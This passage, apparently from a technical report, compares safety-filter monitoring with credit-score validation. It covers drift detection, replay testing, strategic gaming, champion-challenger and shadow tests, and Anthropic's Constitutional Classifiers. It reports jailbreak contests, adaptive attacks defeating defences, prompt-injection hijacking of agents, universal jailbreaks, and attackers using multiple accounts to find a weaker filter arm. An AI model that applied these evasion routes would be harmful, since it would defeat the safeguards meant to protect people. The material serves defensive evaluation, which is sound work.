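
If CUSUM subtracts an allowance of 23 from each day's count, a lasting rise from 20 to 26 blocks a day adds an average of 3 a day to its running total. At the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM would detect this rise in about a week, and the three-standard-deviation limit would take about two weeks.

Real blocks aren't independent, because one user can cause thirty of them in an afternoon. Counting accounts instead of blocks reduces this problem. A service with a hundred topics would also have a false alarm every few days, so it would need stricter limits. The chart can detect an attack only if the filter blocks some of the attempts, for instance while the attackers are still trying out different wordings.

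The number of blocks per account is also informative. If errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more blocks at a false positive rate of 0.05%. But errors often won't be independent. A toxicologist, for example, may trigger the same mistake every day. Three blocks are therefore a good reason for a person to review the account, but not for an automatic ban.

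Clustering can find attacks that the filter never blocks. The developer groups similar requests and looks for groups that are new or growing quickly. Ten thousand copies of one jailbreak template would stand out as a cluster even if every copy had a low score, because the developer compares the cluster's size with its past size, which was zero. Levit and colleagues mention Clio, a system that has clustered millions of Claude conversations. Their own 21 dimensions are fixed in advance, so they can't include a category for requests that nobody anticipated.

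*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, likewise lists comparing embeddings and checking subgroups as techniques separate from measuring the distance between whole distributions. Clustering has two weaknesses. Most new clusters will be harmless, such as questions about a new film, and an attacker who rewords every request may never produce a cluster.

Replay means running the same labeled test set through the filter every day and after every update. Since the test set never changes, any change in the results beyond random variation between runs must come from the system. If the replay results stay steady while the daily block rate moves, the traffic has changed. Replay would have immediately exposed the collapse that Sahoo and colleagues simulated.

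Replay can also reveal changes that an outside supplier hasn't announced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes repeatedly sending fixed prompts to a model and testing whether the probabilities of its first output token have shifted. The method could detect one additional training step, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It detected dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of commercial services. A developer who rents a filter from another company could use the same check.

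A fixed test set contains only known attacks, so the developer also needs fresh labels from live traffic. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that combines a few human labels with many labels from a language model and raises an alarm when the estimated error rate gets too high. In the paper's test, a small model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and one version of the monitor raised the alarm at about step 498 on average. A larger model had also failed to answer those questions, so mistakes were common. If only 30 passed exchanges in a million are harmful, such a monitor would need far more labels, for the same reason that estimating missed harm does.

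## What happens to validation when people adapt to the score?

Before a bank relies on a new scorecard, it usually tests the scorecard on people who applied later than those in the data used to build it. This test, called out-of-time validation, works if the later cases would have looked the same whichever model the bank was using. But lenders and borrowers sometimes change their behaviour because of a score, so a scorecard can pass the test and fail soon afterwards. People who attack safety filters constantly adapt to them, so a filter's recall on last year's attacks is a poor guide to its recall on next year's.

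### Testing on later cases

A bank might build a scorecard on applicants from 2022 and 2023 and test it on applicants from 2024. A random sample held back from 2022 and 2023 would be an easier test, because it comes from the same economy and marketing campaigns. The later sample shows how much accuracy the scorecard loses in a year of ordinary change.

Let $D(f)$ be the mix of cases that arrives while model $f$ is making the decisions. The test measures the new model's error on cases that arrived under the old model, but the bank wants to know its error on the cases that will arrive once the new one is in use:

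$$\text{measured: } \mathrm{error}\bigl(f_{\text{new}},\, D(f_{\text{old}})\bigr) \qquad \text{wanted: } \mathrm{error}\bigl(f_{\text{new}},\, D(f_{\text{new}})\bigr)$$

The two are equal if $D$ doesn't depend on the model. When it does, researchers speak of performative prediction.

A new model can look better than it is when it is compared with a score that people have already adapted to. In *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024), a new model separated good borrowers from bad ones better than a credit bureau's score did on out-of-time data. Borrowers had a reason to try to raise their bureau scores, but no reason to try to raise a score that nobody used yet. The test can't show whether the new model did better because of this difference or because it is a better model.

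### A default model that passed and then failed

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. The share that lenders securitized (pooled and sold to investors) rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer had noticed in an interview, so a lender that planned to sell the loan had little reason to find out more. The published version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even when the unreported ones looked bad.

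Interest rates fit this account. In 1997, the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using most of the other information they had.

The researchers fitted a model of defaults to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which share of later loans would default within two years. The model predicted about 6% for loans issued in 2004, but 13.9% defaulted. The researchers then tried refitting the model each year on all earlier loans, and finally gave it the actual future change in house prices, which no real forecaster would have had. The table shows how many percentage points too low each version's prediction was.

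| Loans issued in | Model fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices explain a good part of the later failures, but not why the model also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for loans with little documentation, where a loan officer's own inquiries would have mattered most. The data cover the whole market rather than individual lenders, so other changes in the same years may have contributed.

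The most worrying result for a validation team comes from a control test. Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults on those from 1999, then did the same for loans from 2000. The average error was close to zero. The model had passed what amounts to an out-of-time validation just before it began to fail.

Borrowers could have caused the same failure by raising their credit scores without becoming safer. Rajan and colleagues looked for this in a second data set that tracked scores after the loan. A temporarily inflated score should soon fall. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model had failed worst on those with low scores, so manipulation doesn't seem to explain this case.

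### A score that is rewarded for the defaults it causes

A score can also change the outcome it predicts. When somebody applies for credit, the lender requests their credit report, and this inquiry can lower their score. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) uses a scoring rule that counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. People whose inquiries are just under 14 days apart have probably behaved much like people whose inquiries are just over 14 days apart, and the difference doesn't alter what their credit reports contain, but the second group has an extra inquiry counted in their scores. Comparing the two groups (a regression discontinuity design) therefore isolates the effect of the score itself.

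The extra inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but among people with earlier derogatory entries, such as seriously late payments, default over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points. Duarte and Fonseca conclude that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for this group. A lower score presumably leads to more expensive credit or a refusal, and people already short of money are less able to cope with either.

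The design is convincing because few people would time their applications around the 14th day. Strictly, its results apply only to people who make inquiries about two weeks apart, and these people may differ from other borrowers.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 borrowers have low scores and 1,000 have high ones, and the low scores cause 30 people to default who would otherwise have repaid. Out-of-time validation counts these extra defaults as correct predictions.

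| | Score has no effect | Score causes 30 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among low scorers | 100 | 130 |
| Defaults among high scorers | 50 | 50 |
| KS, which here equals Gini | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Mean squared error of the best possible forecast | 0.069 | 0.080 |

The KS statistic rises by a third, although the score contains no new information about anybody. KS measures the separation between the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters, and it rises because the extra defaults all fall among people with low scores. The forecast error increases because an event with a 13% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance.

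Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from everyone else. When accuracy is measured by squared error, the company has this incentive only for people who are more likely to repay than to default. Raising someone's actual default probability from 60% to 70% would make the forecast more accurate.

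Something similar could happen with a filter. If it wrongly blocks a chemistry student's question, the student may reword it several times, and a reviewer may mistake the rewording for evasion and label the exchange harmful. The wrongful block would then be counted as correct in the next test.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models adaptation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change their own features, at a cost, before Jury classifies them. Jury's goal is to classify Contestant correctly based on the original features. In the paper's example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

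An applicant changes their features only when acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. Suppose the pass mark is 50, as in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), and only people with a true score of 50 or more are good risks. Scores are whole numbers, a loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10. Applicants with 31 to 49 points will then pay to raise their scores to 50, since the largest increase they need, 19 points, costs $190.

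The lender can respond by raising the pass mark to 69. An applicant with 50 points will pay $190 for the missing 19, but one with 49 would have to pay $200 and would gain nothing. The lender's decisions are perfect again, but good applicants with 50 to 68 points now have to buy points to pass.

This solution works only if everyone pays the same known price per point. If some people can buy points for $5 each, those with as few as 30 will reach 69. If others have to pay $20 each, good applicants with 50 to 59 points will give up. If points are free, everyone will reach any pass mark the lender publishes.

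Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal strategies for cases where the cost of a change depends on separate values for the starting point and the end point, as with the price of books. They proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of finding a classifier that is only locally optimal.

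They also tried their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing the link to malware defeats its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their estimate of how hard the features were to change was only roughly right.

People can try to raise a score without gaming it. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* reports a randomized trial of a loan that lenders sell to people who want a better credit score. On average, the loan changed neither the score nor the chance of having one. People who already had loans did worse and people without loans did better, so the product gave lenders useful information about who could handle a debt.

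### A field test in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) used an experiment to estimate how hard it is to game a score. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that imitated lenders' apps, which score borrowers by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented real loans, so the app paid people according to whether it classified them as, for example, high earners.

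In some weeks, the app offered money for a single change, such as sending more texts. The responses showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. Gaming was 2.5 times as easy for people at the 90th percentile as for those at the 10th.

The researchers then built two rules for each target. To predict income, the standard rule took off 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule, which allowed for how hard each behaviour was to change, took off only 0.107 cents and relied more on behaviour that was harder to fake.

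The standard rule's typical error, averaged over the targets, was $4.00 when participants didn't know the rule and $4.93, or 23% higher, when they could see it. The robust rule's error was $4.31 when participants could see it, about 8% above that $4.00. With no reward for gaming, the robust rule was only slightly less accurate than the standard one, with an error of $3.75 compared with $3.70.

The experiment used simple rules with three characteristics, and the rule for income explained only about 2% of the differences between participants. It is therefore better evidence of how people react to a rule than of how well a robust credit score would perform.

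Lenders more often keep the rule secret and retrain the model from time to time. Hardt and colleagues object that secrets leak and that outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, repeated retraining sometimes performed badly, and it converged slowly or not at all. Each new version corrected for the last round of gaming but led to another round.

A filter developer could borrow the idea of relying on features that are hard to change. An attacker can easily reword a request but can't as easily give up the useful content of the answer, because that content is what the attacker wants. This is a good argument for scoring answers as well as requests.

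### Why filters are easier to game than scorecards

Someone who tests a credit score by applying repeatedly may lower it through the extra inquiries, but testing a filter costs almost nothing. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI models misbehave, and 62,000 succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800, or about ten cents per attempt and less than $3 per success.

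Only 3.4% of the attempts worked, but if each attempt independently had that chance, someone who tried 25 times would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tried 100 times would have a 97% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban accounts that keep trying, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Filter users also get feedback faster than borrowers, who may wait weeks to see whether a change has improved their score. A user sees within seconds whether the filter has blocked a request, and can use each refusal to plan the next attempt.

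A successful jailbreak is also easy to copy and will often work for other users, whereas one borrower's better score doesn't help anyone else. Suppose the filter on the imaginary service catches 90% of the 10,000 harmful exchanges, so 1,000 get through. If the people behind half of the 10,000 switch to a shared method that always works, 5,500 get through and recall falls to 45%. Recall on the old test set is still 90%, because the filter hasn't changed.

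### Fixed attack sets and testers who adapt

A developer could copy the bank's procedure and test a filter on attacks newer than its training data. This is better than testing on a random part of that data. But people designed those attacks to get past earlier filters, and nobody has yet tried to defeat the new one.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

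Government evaluators have found the same pattern. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether prompt injection could take over an AI agent. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on a version of Claude. CAISI and British testers then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. In a separate check on five tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

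These results concern a model's own resistance, so they don't directly measure a filter's recall. For filters, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the strongest known attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful test prompts past a deployed classifier.

An adaptive test doesn't measure recall in real traffic either, because most people who send harmful requests are not expert testers. Suppose a filter catches 95% of ordinary harmful requests and 10% of expertly adapted ones. If 5% of harmful requests are expertly adapted, overall recall is about 91%. That average hides the filter's low recall on requests from the people who have put in the most effort and may be the most dangerous, so a developer should report recall separately for each kind of request.

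The choice of attacks can mislead even a careful evaluator. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study on how this choice can undermine claims that monitoring systems are reliable.

A developer can still use a bank's out-of-time validation to measure a filter's false positive rate, but needs a different test for recall. Harmless users mostly don't try to influence the filter, so last month's harmless traffic is a fair sample of next month's unless the mix of topics or languages changes.

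### Repeated red-teaming

The obvious substitute is to attack each new version before launch and keep attacking it afterward. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes using human testers and over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search to find universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. The company also planned to continue the automated search during deployment.

The amount of effort doesn't show how safe the result is. According to the security vendor Penligent, the same system card reports that British government testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but the testers expected further work to turn up similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that one jailbreak of the earlier GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious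 cyber query OpenAI supplied.

A test that finds no successful attacks is also hard to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because attacks are not random draws from a fixed population. After 10,000 failed attempts, the next person may try something that none of the testers considered. Public contests help by bringing in many people with different ideas, and CAISI argues that they show more accurately how defences will hold up against real adversaries.

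### Effort needed to find a failure

If testers nearly always get through in the end, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But when it tested two systems released six months apart on requests about biological misuse, expert testers needed 10 minutes to get through the first and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

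Part of that difference arose because a publicly known weakness was enough to get past the first system, while the second required a new attack. Once somebody publishes that attack, the next person may need only 10 minutes to get past the second system too.

The figures also vary by type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this kind of testing, the speaker says the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other types of harm. So a developer needs a separate figure for each type, and shouldn't quote the best one for the whole system.

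OpenAI also gave UK AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models, among other help. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but an hour of testing with such access isn't comparable to an hour of an outsider's work. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

A few tests also give a very imprecise estimate. Suppose that three teams attack a filter for up to 40 hours each. One succeeds after 7 hours, one after 20, and the third never does. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the estimated average time to a failure is the total time divided by the number of successes:

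$$\frac{7 + 20 + 40}{2} \approx 34 \text{ hours}$$

The 95% range runs from about 9 to 280 hours. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because teams learn as they go. A single figure such as 7 hours can be used to tell a weak filter from a strong one, but not to tell two strong filters apart.

### Speed of repair

A developer that expects failures can at least limit how long each one lasts. The number of harmful exchanges that get through with a particular method is roughly

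$$\text{missed harm} = \text{successful uses per day} \times (\text{days to notice} + \text{days to repair})$$

If people use a method successfully 100 times a day, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and two more to repair the filter, 1,200 exchanges get through. Halving the time to notice would prevent 500 of them, while halving the repair time would prevent 100. A developer that measures its response time from the first report will therefore leave out most of these exchanges. The first use is hard to date, but once the developer knows what to look for, it can search old traffic for the method.

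A quick repair may block only the exact wording of the reported jailbreak and let slightly different wording through. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and then retests. The retest should include variations that the repair team hasn't seen and a sample of recent harmless traffic, because a hurried repair can also easily block too much.

Speed of repair is also a poor measure for the most severe harms. An answer that has reached someone planning an attack can't be taken back, so for requests about weapons, the effort needed to bypass the filter the first time matters more. For models whose weights anyone can download, there is no repair time to measure. UK AISI points out that users can disable the filters around such models, and that the developer can't patch copies it no longer hosts.

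## How should a new filter be tested against the one in use?

Lenders compare a new model with the current one through champion-challenger testing, in which the new model handles a random share of cases. A safety team can use this method to learn which of two filters refuses fewer harmless users, but it can seldom learn which one misses less harm, because misses are too rare and people with several accounts can look for the weaker filter. To compare missed harm, the team does better to run the new filter on the same traffic without acting on its decisions, read the exchanges on which the two filters disagree, and have people attack both equally hard.

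### How lenders run a challenger

Champion/challenger testing comes from the software banks use to manage existing credit accounts, where they repeatedly decide whose limit to raise and which late payer to call first. According to FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, the company launched its own system, TRIAD, in the mid-1980s. Such products became known as adaptive control systems. In 2007, the FDIC wrote that many large banks used TRIAD or a similar system, while smaller banks might lack the money or infrastructure for one.

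In credit scoring, the strategy in use is called the champion, and a new one tested against it is called a challenger. Taylor's *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control* describes giving the challenger a small, randomly chosen percentage of cases, so that most customers still get the strategy the bank expects to be best. The choice is random because a branch manager choosing the test cases might pick the easy ones.

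The bank then has to wait for results. FICO's *Adaptive Control* notes that the full effect of an action may take months or years to appear, and recommends running several challengers at once to save time. However, testing more challengers increases the chance of a false positive. If a bank tests five and none is really better than the champion, there is still roughly a 10% chance that at least one will look significantly better.

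A challenger that outperforms the champion becomes the new champion, and new challengers then compete against it. The bank should define "outperforms" before it sees any results, since a challenger with a lower bad rate may also accept fewer customers and earn less. A better model isn't always worth switching to right away. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of the switch as an economic problem, in which a challenger that uses new data improves as the data accumulate. The bank weighs that improvement against the cost of buying the data and retraining, and values later gains less than earlier ones.

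### Swap sets

When two models make the same decision about a case, that case can't show which model is better. Lenders therefore look at the swap set, which *Selling a Credit Score* defines as the applicants one model would approve and the other would not. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) recommends this analysis whenever a bank replaces a scorecard.

Suppose an old and a new scorecard would each accept 700 of 1,000 applicants, and both would accept 620 of the same people. The new scorecard swaps in 80 people and swaps out 80 others. If 6% of those swapped in and 14% of those swapped out would default, switching avoids about six bad loans. FICO reports that at common cut-offs such as 680 and 740, borrowers whom its Score 10 models moved above the cut-off repaid better than those they moved below it.

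A bank often can't do this calculation from its own records, because it has no repayment data on people it rejected but the new scorecard would accept. If it runs the new scorecard as a live challenger, it lends to some of these people and sees how they repay. This is the best reason for a lender to accept the cost and delay of a live test.

Swapping applicants also changes the figures that a bank uses to monitor a scorecard. Kritzinger and van Vuuren, in *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring*, describe a scorecard with a Gini of 36% among accepted applicants at development and 48% after launch. The rise doesn't by itself show that the scorecard improved, because the new scorecard had changed which applicants were accepted. Their swap-set Gini adjusts the development figure for that change and comes to 45%, so the change accounts for about 9 of the 12 points.

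Filters also have swap sets. The table below gives invented figures for two filters on the imaginary service, where 100 of every million exchanges are harmful.

| Per million exchanges | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters block | 65 | 300 |
| Only the champion blocks | 5 | 200 |
| Only the challenger blocks | 15 | 100 |
| Neither blocks | 15 | 999,300 |

The champion refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges and misses 30 harmful ones per million. The challenger is better on both counts, refusing 0.04% and missing 20.

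A careless test could easily reverse this result. A team's labeled examples from live traffic tend to be exchanges that the champion blocked, because those are the ones people reviewed. The champion blocked all 70 of the harmful exchanges among them, so its measured recall is 100%, while the challenger catches 65, or 93%. The data leaves out the 15 harmful exchanges that only the challenger would have caught.

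### How large a live test has to be

To compare two rates of rare events, a developer needs about this many cases in each arm of the test:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of detecting a difference at 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power).

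| Difference to detect | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| Default rates of 5% and 4% | about 7,000 loans |
| Wrong-refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.04% | about 0.7 million harmless exchanges |
| Missed harm of 30 and 20 per million | about 3.9 million labeled passes |

The first two rows both describe a relative fall of one-fifth, but the second needs a hundred times as many cases because wrong refusals are a hundred times rarer than defaults.

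A busy service can collect 0.7 million exchanges quickly. Nearly everything that passes is harmless, so reviewers only have to read and label the blocked exchanges, about 740 across both arms. A developer that handles a million exchanges a day can also use unequal arms. If it sends 5% of traffic to the challenger, the rest measures the champion's rate so precisely that the challenger needs only about 335,000 exchanges, which takes a week.

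The formula assumes that wrong refusals are independent, but one toxicologist's questions may cause dozens of them. If each account sends 50 exchanges during the test and wrong refusals have a correlation of 0.02 within an account, the developer needs twice as many exchanges. The developer should still assign each account to a single filter. Otherwise a user who repeats a refused question may get a different answer for no apparent reason.

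A live test can show which filter refuses fewer harmless users, but it will seldom show which one misses less harm. Cutting misses from 30 to 20 per million exchanges would raise recall from 70% to 80%, which any developer would want to know about. To detect that difference, though, the developer would have to label 7.8 million passed exchanges, which would contain about 200 misses, with all the problems that grading such a sample brings. Detecting a difference between 3 and 2 misses per million on a single topic would take ten times as many labels.

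### How attackers spoil a live split

A random split also assumes that one arm doesn't affect the other. This mostly holds for borrowers, because few know a test is running, but it may not hold for attackers, who keep probing the filter and can use several accounts. If accounts are split equally, an attacker with five has a 94% chance of having at least one in each arm. If 5% of accounts get the challenger, an attacker with 20 has a 64% chance of reaching it. Even without knowing about the test, the attacker can notice that a request fails on one account and works on another.

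Suppose the imaginary service splits its 100 million exchanges equally between the two filters in the swap-set table. Each arm gets 5,000 harmful exchanges. The champion misses 1,500 and the challenger misses 1,000, or 30 and 20 per million exchanges. In the worst case, everyone whose request was blocked tries again through an account in the other arm. The champion then passes 750 requests that the challenger blocked, and the challenger passes 250 that the champion blocked.

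The measured rates rise to 45 and 25 per million. The gap has doubled although neither filter has changed, so the developer would overestimate the benefit of switching. The test also causes harm, because 3,500 harmful exchanges get through in total, compared with 3,000 if the champion had handled all the traffic and 2,000 if the challenger had. A determined person with accounts in both arms can get a request through unless both filters would block it.

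Assigning people by payment card or organization would make this kind of shopping around harder, though it wouldn't stop someone with several cards. It is safer to run both filters on the challenger's arm and block whatever either one flags. That arm is then at least as strict as the champion on every request, and the logs still record which filter flagged it. In the example, this arm would refuse 0.06% of its users' harmless exchanges.

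### Shadow deployment and the disagreements

In a shadow deployment, the new filter scores live traffic and the developer records its decisions without acting on them. This is much more useful to a filter developer than to a lender, because a person can read an exchange and judge it regardless of which filter would have blocked it. A lender testing a scorecard this way learns little, because it makes no loans to the applicants whom only the new scorecard would approve and so can't see whether they would repay.

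Both filters score the same exchanges, so the developer can ignore all those on which they agree. If $b$ is the share of exchanges on which only the champion makes a given kind of mistake and $c$ the share on which only the challenger does, the number of exchanges needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

For wrong refusals, $b$ is 200 per million and $c$ is 100 per million, so the comparison needs 235,000 exchanges, while a live test would need 1.4 million across its two arms. For missed harm, $b$ is 15 per million and $c$ is 5 per million, so the comparison needs about 1.6 million exchanges. The filters disagree on 320 exchanges per million, so reviewers would read only about 500 of the 1.6 million. Those 500 labels would be as informative as 7.8 million in a live split, because the harm that both filters miss cancels out of the comparison.

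These savings depend on how much the two filters' mistakes overlap, which the developer learns only after the shadow run starts. Showing that a cheaper filter is no worse also takes more data than showing that a better one is better. If the two filters have the same miss rate, the developer would need about 5 million exchanges and 1,600 disagreements to rule out an increase of 5 misses per million.

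Reviewing disagreements has already proved useful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Claude, after each response, for a short assessment of whether the conversation was harmful. On Claude Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. That figure measures agreement with another classifier, not the method's recall. Since June 2026, the assessments have also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and the company has used them to improve its other classifiers.

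The comparison may also show that the developer should keep both filters. The FDIC describes banks that use two scores and treat applicants who pass one cut-off but fail the other as a gray area. These banks then track losses for each combination. In the imaginary service, blocking whatever either filter flags would halve the champion's misses to 15 per million and raise wrong refusals from 0.05% to 0.06%. Before keeping both, it would be fair to check how many misses the challenger alone would have at a threshold that also wrongly refused 0.06%.

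A shadow run doesn't reveal harm that both filters miss, so the developer still has to estimate that harm by sampling. If the champion stops an exchange before the model answers, the developer has to generate the answer privately to test a challenger that scores answers. A shadow run also doesn't test the blocking mechanism. In the first red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues traced one apparently successful attack to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

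Some traffic may not reach either filter. An internal setting at Anthropic left 133 million contractor exchanges unfiltered and, according to The Next Web, also switched off the logging. Any comparison based on the logs would have missed those exchanges.

The most important weakness is that people don't adapt to a challenger that blocks nothing. Some of the 15 harmful exchanges per million that only the challenger catches will be requests that somebody reworded until the champion let them through. People can do the same to the challenger once it starts blocking, so its advantage may shrink soon after launch. As with out-of-time validation, the result is reliable for wrong refusals but overstates recall.

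### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of one filter replacing another. In the first paper, Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output as it appeared. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a method that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten.

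That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version on a constitution about chemical weapons only. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in the sample of 5,000 conversations and blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without a filter. An improved version with the wider constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic. So the evidence of resistance to human attackers came from a different filter than the low refusal rate.

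In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published Constitutional Classifiers++, which compares four systems:

- The **last-generation system** is a new implementation of the first design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs.
- The **exchange classifier** reads the output together with the input. This makes it harder to hide a request in pieces or to have the model answer in code.
- The **two-stage cascade** uses a smaller classifier to screen everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
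- The **production system** replaces the first stage with a very cheap linear probe of the main model's internal activations. When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the final score combines the two with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. For the cascade, they set the second stage to flag 0.1% when used alone, and the first stage to pass the vast majority of known attacks to it. They ran the production system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and its first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

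The measure of robustness was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that paid testers found. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The last column adds 95% intervals, calculated by assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process).

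| System | Model guarded | Relative computing cost | Production refusals | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) |
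| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system was the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate, but its interval covers most of the interval for the last-generation system. A direct comparison is better, because intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, and 14 vulnerabilities had been spread at random among all their queries, the production system would have had about a 15% chance of getting one or none, so luck could easily explain the difference. If the measured rates are the true ones, confirming the difference with 80% power would take about a million queries against each system.

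The evidence for reading inputs and outputs together is somewhat stronger. The three newer systems share this design and had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the design made no difference, a result this favorable would occur about 4% of the time.

Even that calculation treats four separate campaigns as one experiment. For the cascade and the production system, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top bounty to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal attacks, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the later testers more effective, so the results may understate the improvement. The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little in their first comparison because robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

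The query counts also depend partly on the filter, because they include only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This cutoff was meant to exclude people using the free access for something else. One tester may also turn a single trick into several vulnerabilities, in which case the true intervals are wider.

Time to discovery doesn't give a clear ranking either. The only high-risk attack on the production system took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four. Yet the exchange classifier's one universal attack took 100 hours to find. No one in the bounty program found an attack on the cascade that got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

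### The 87% drop in refusals

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the new system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.05% is a flag rate, though Anthropic also calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons and protected an older model.

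The research paper's own comparison is closer to like for like. The last-generation design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the production system's refusal rate is about 32% lower. But the production system refused more traffic than the two systems just before it. Its clearest advantage is that it needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power. That is a good reason to replace a filter, as long as the developer presents it as the reason.

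### Replacements since January 2026

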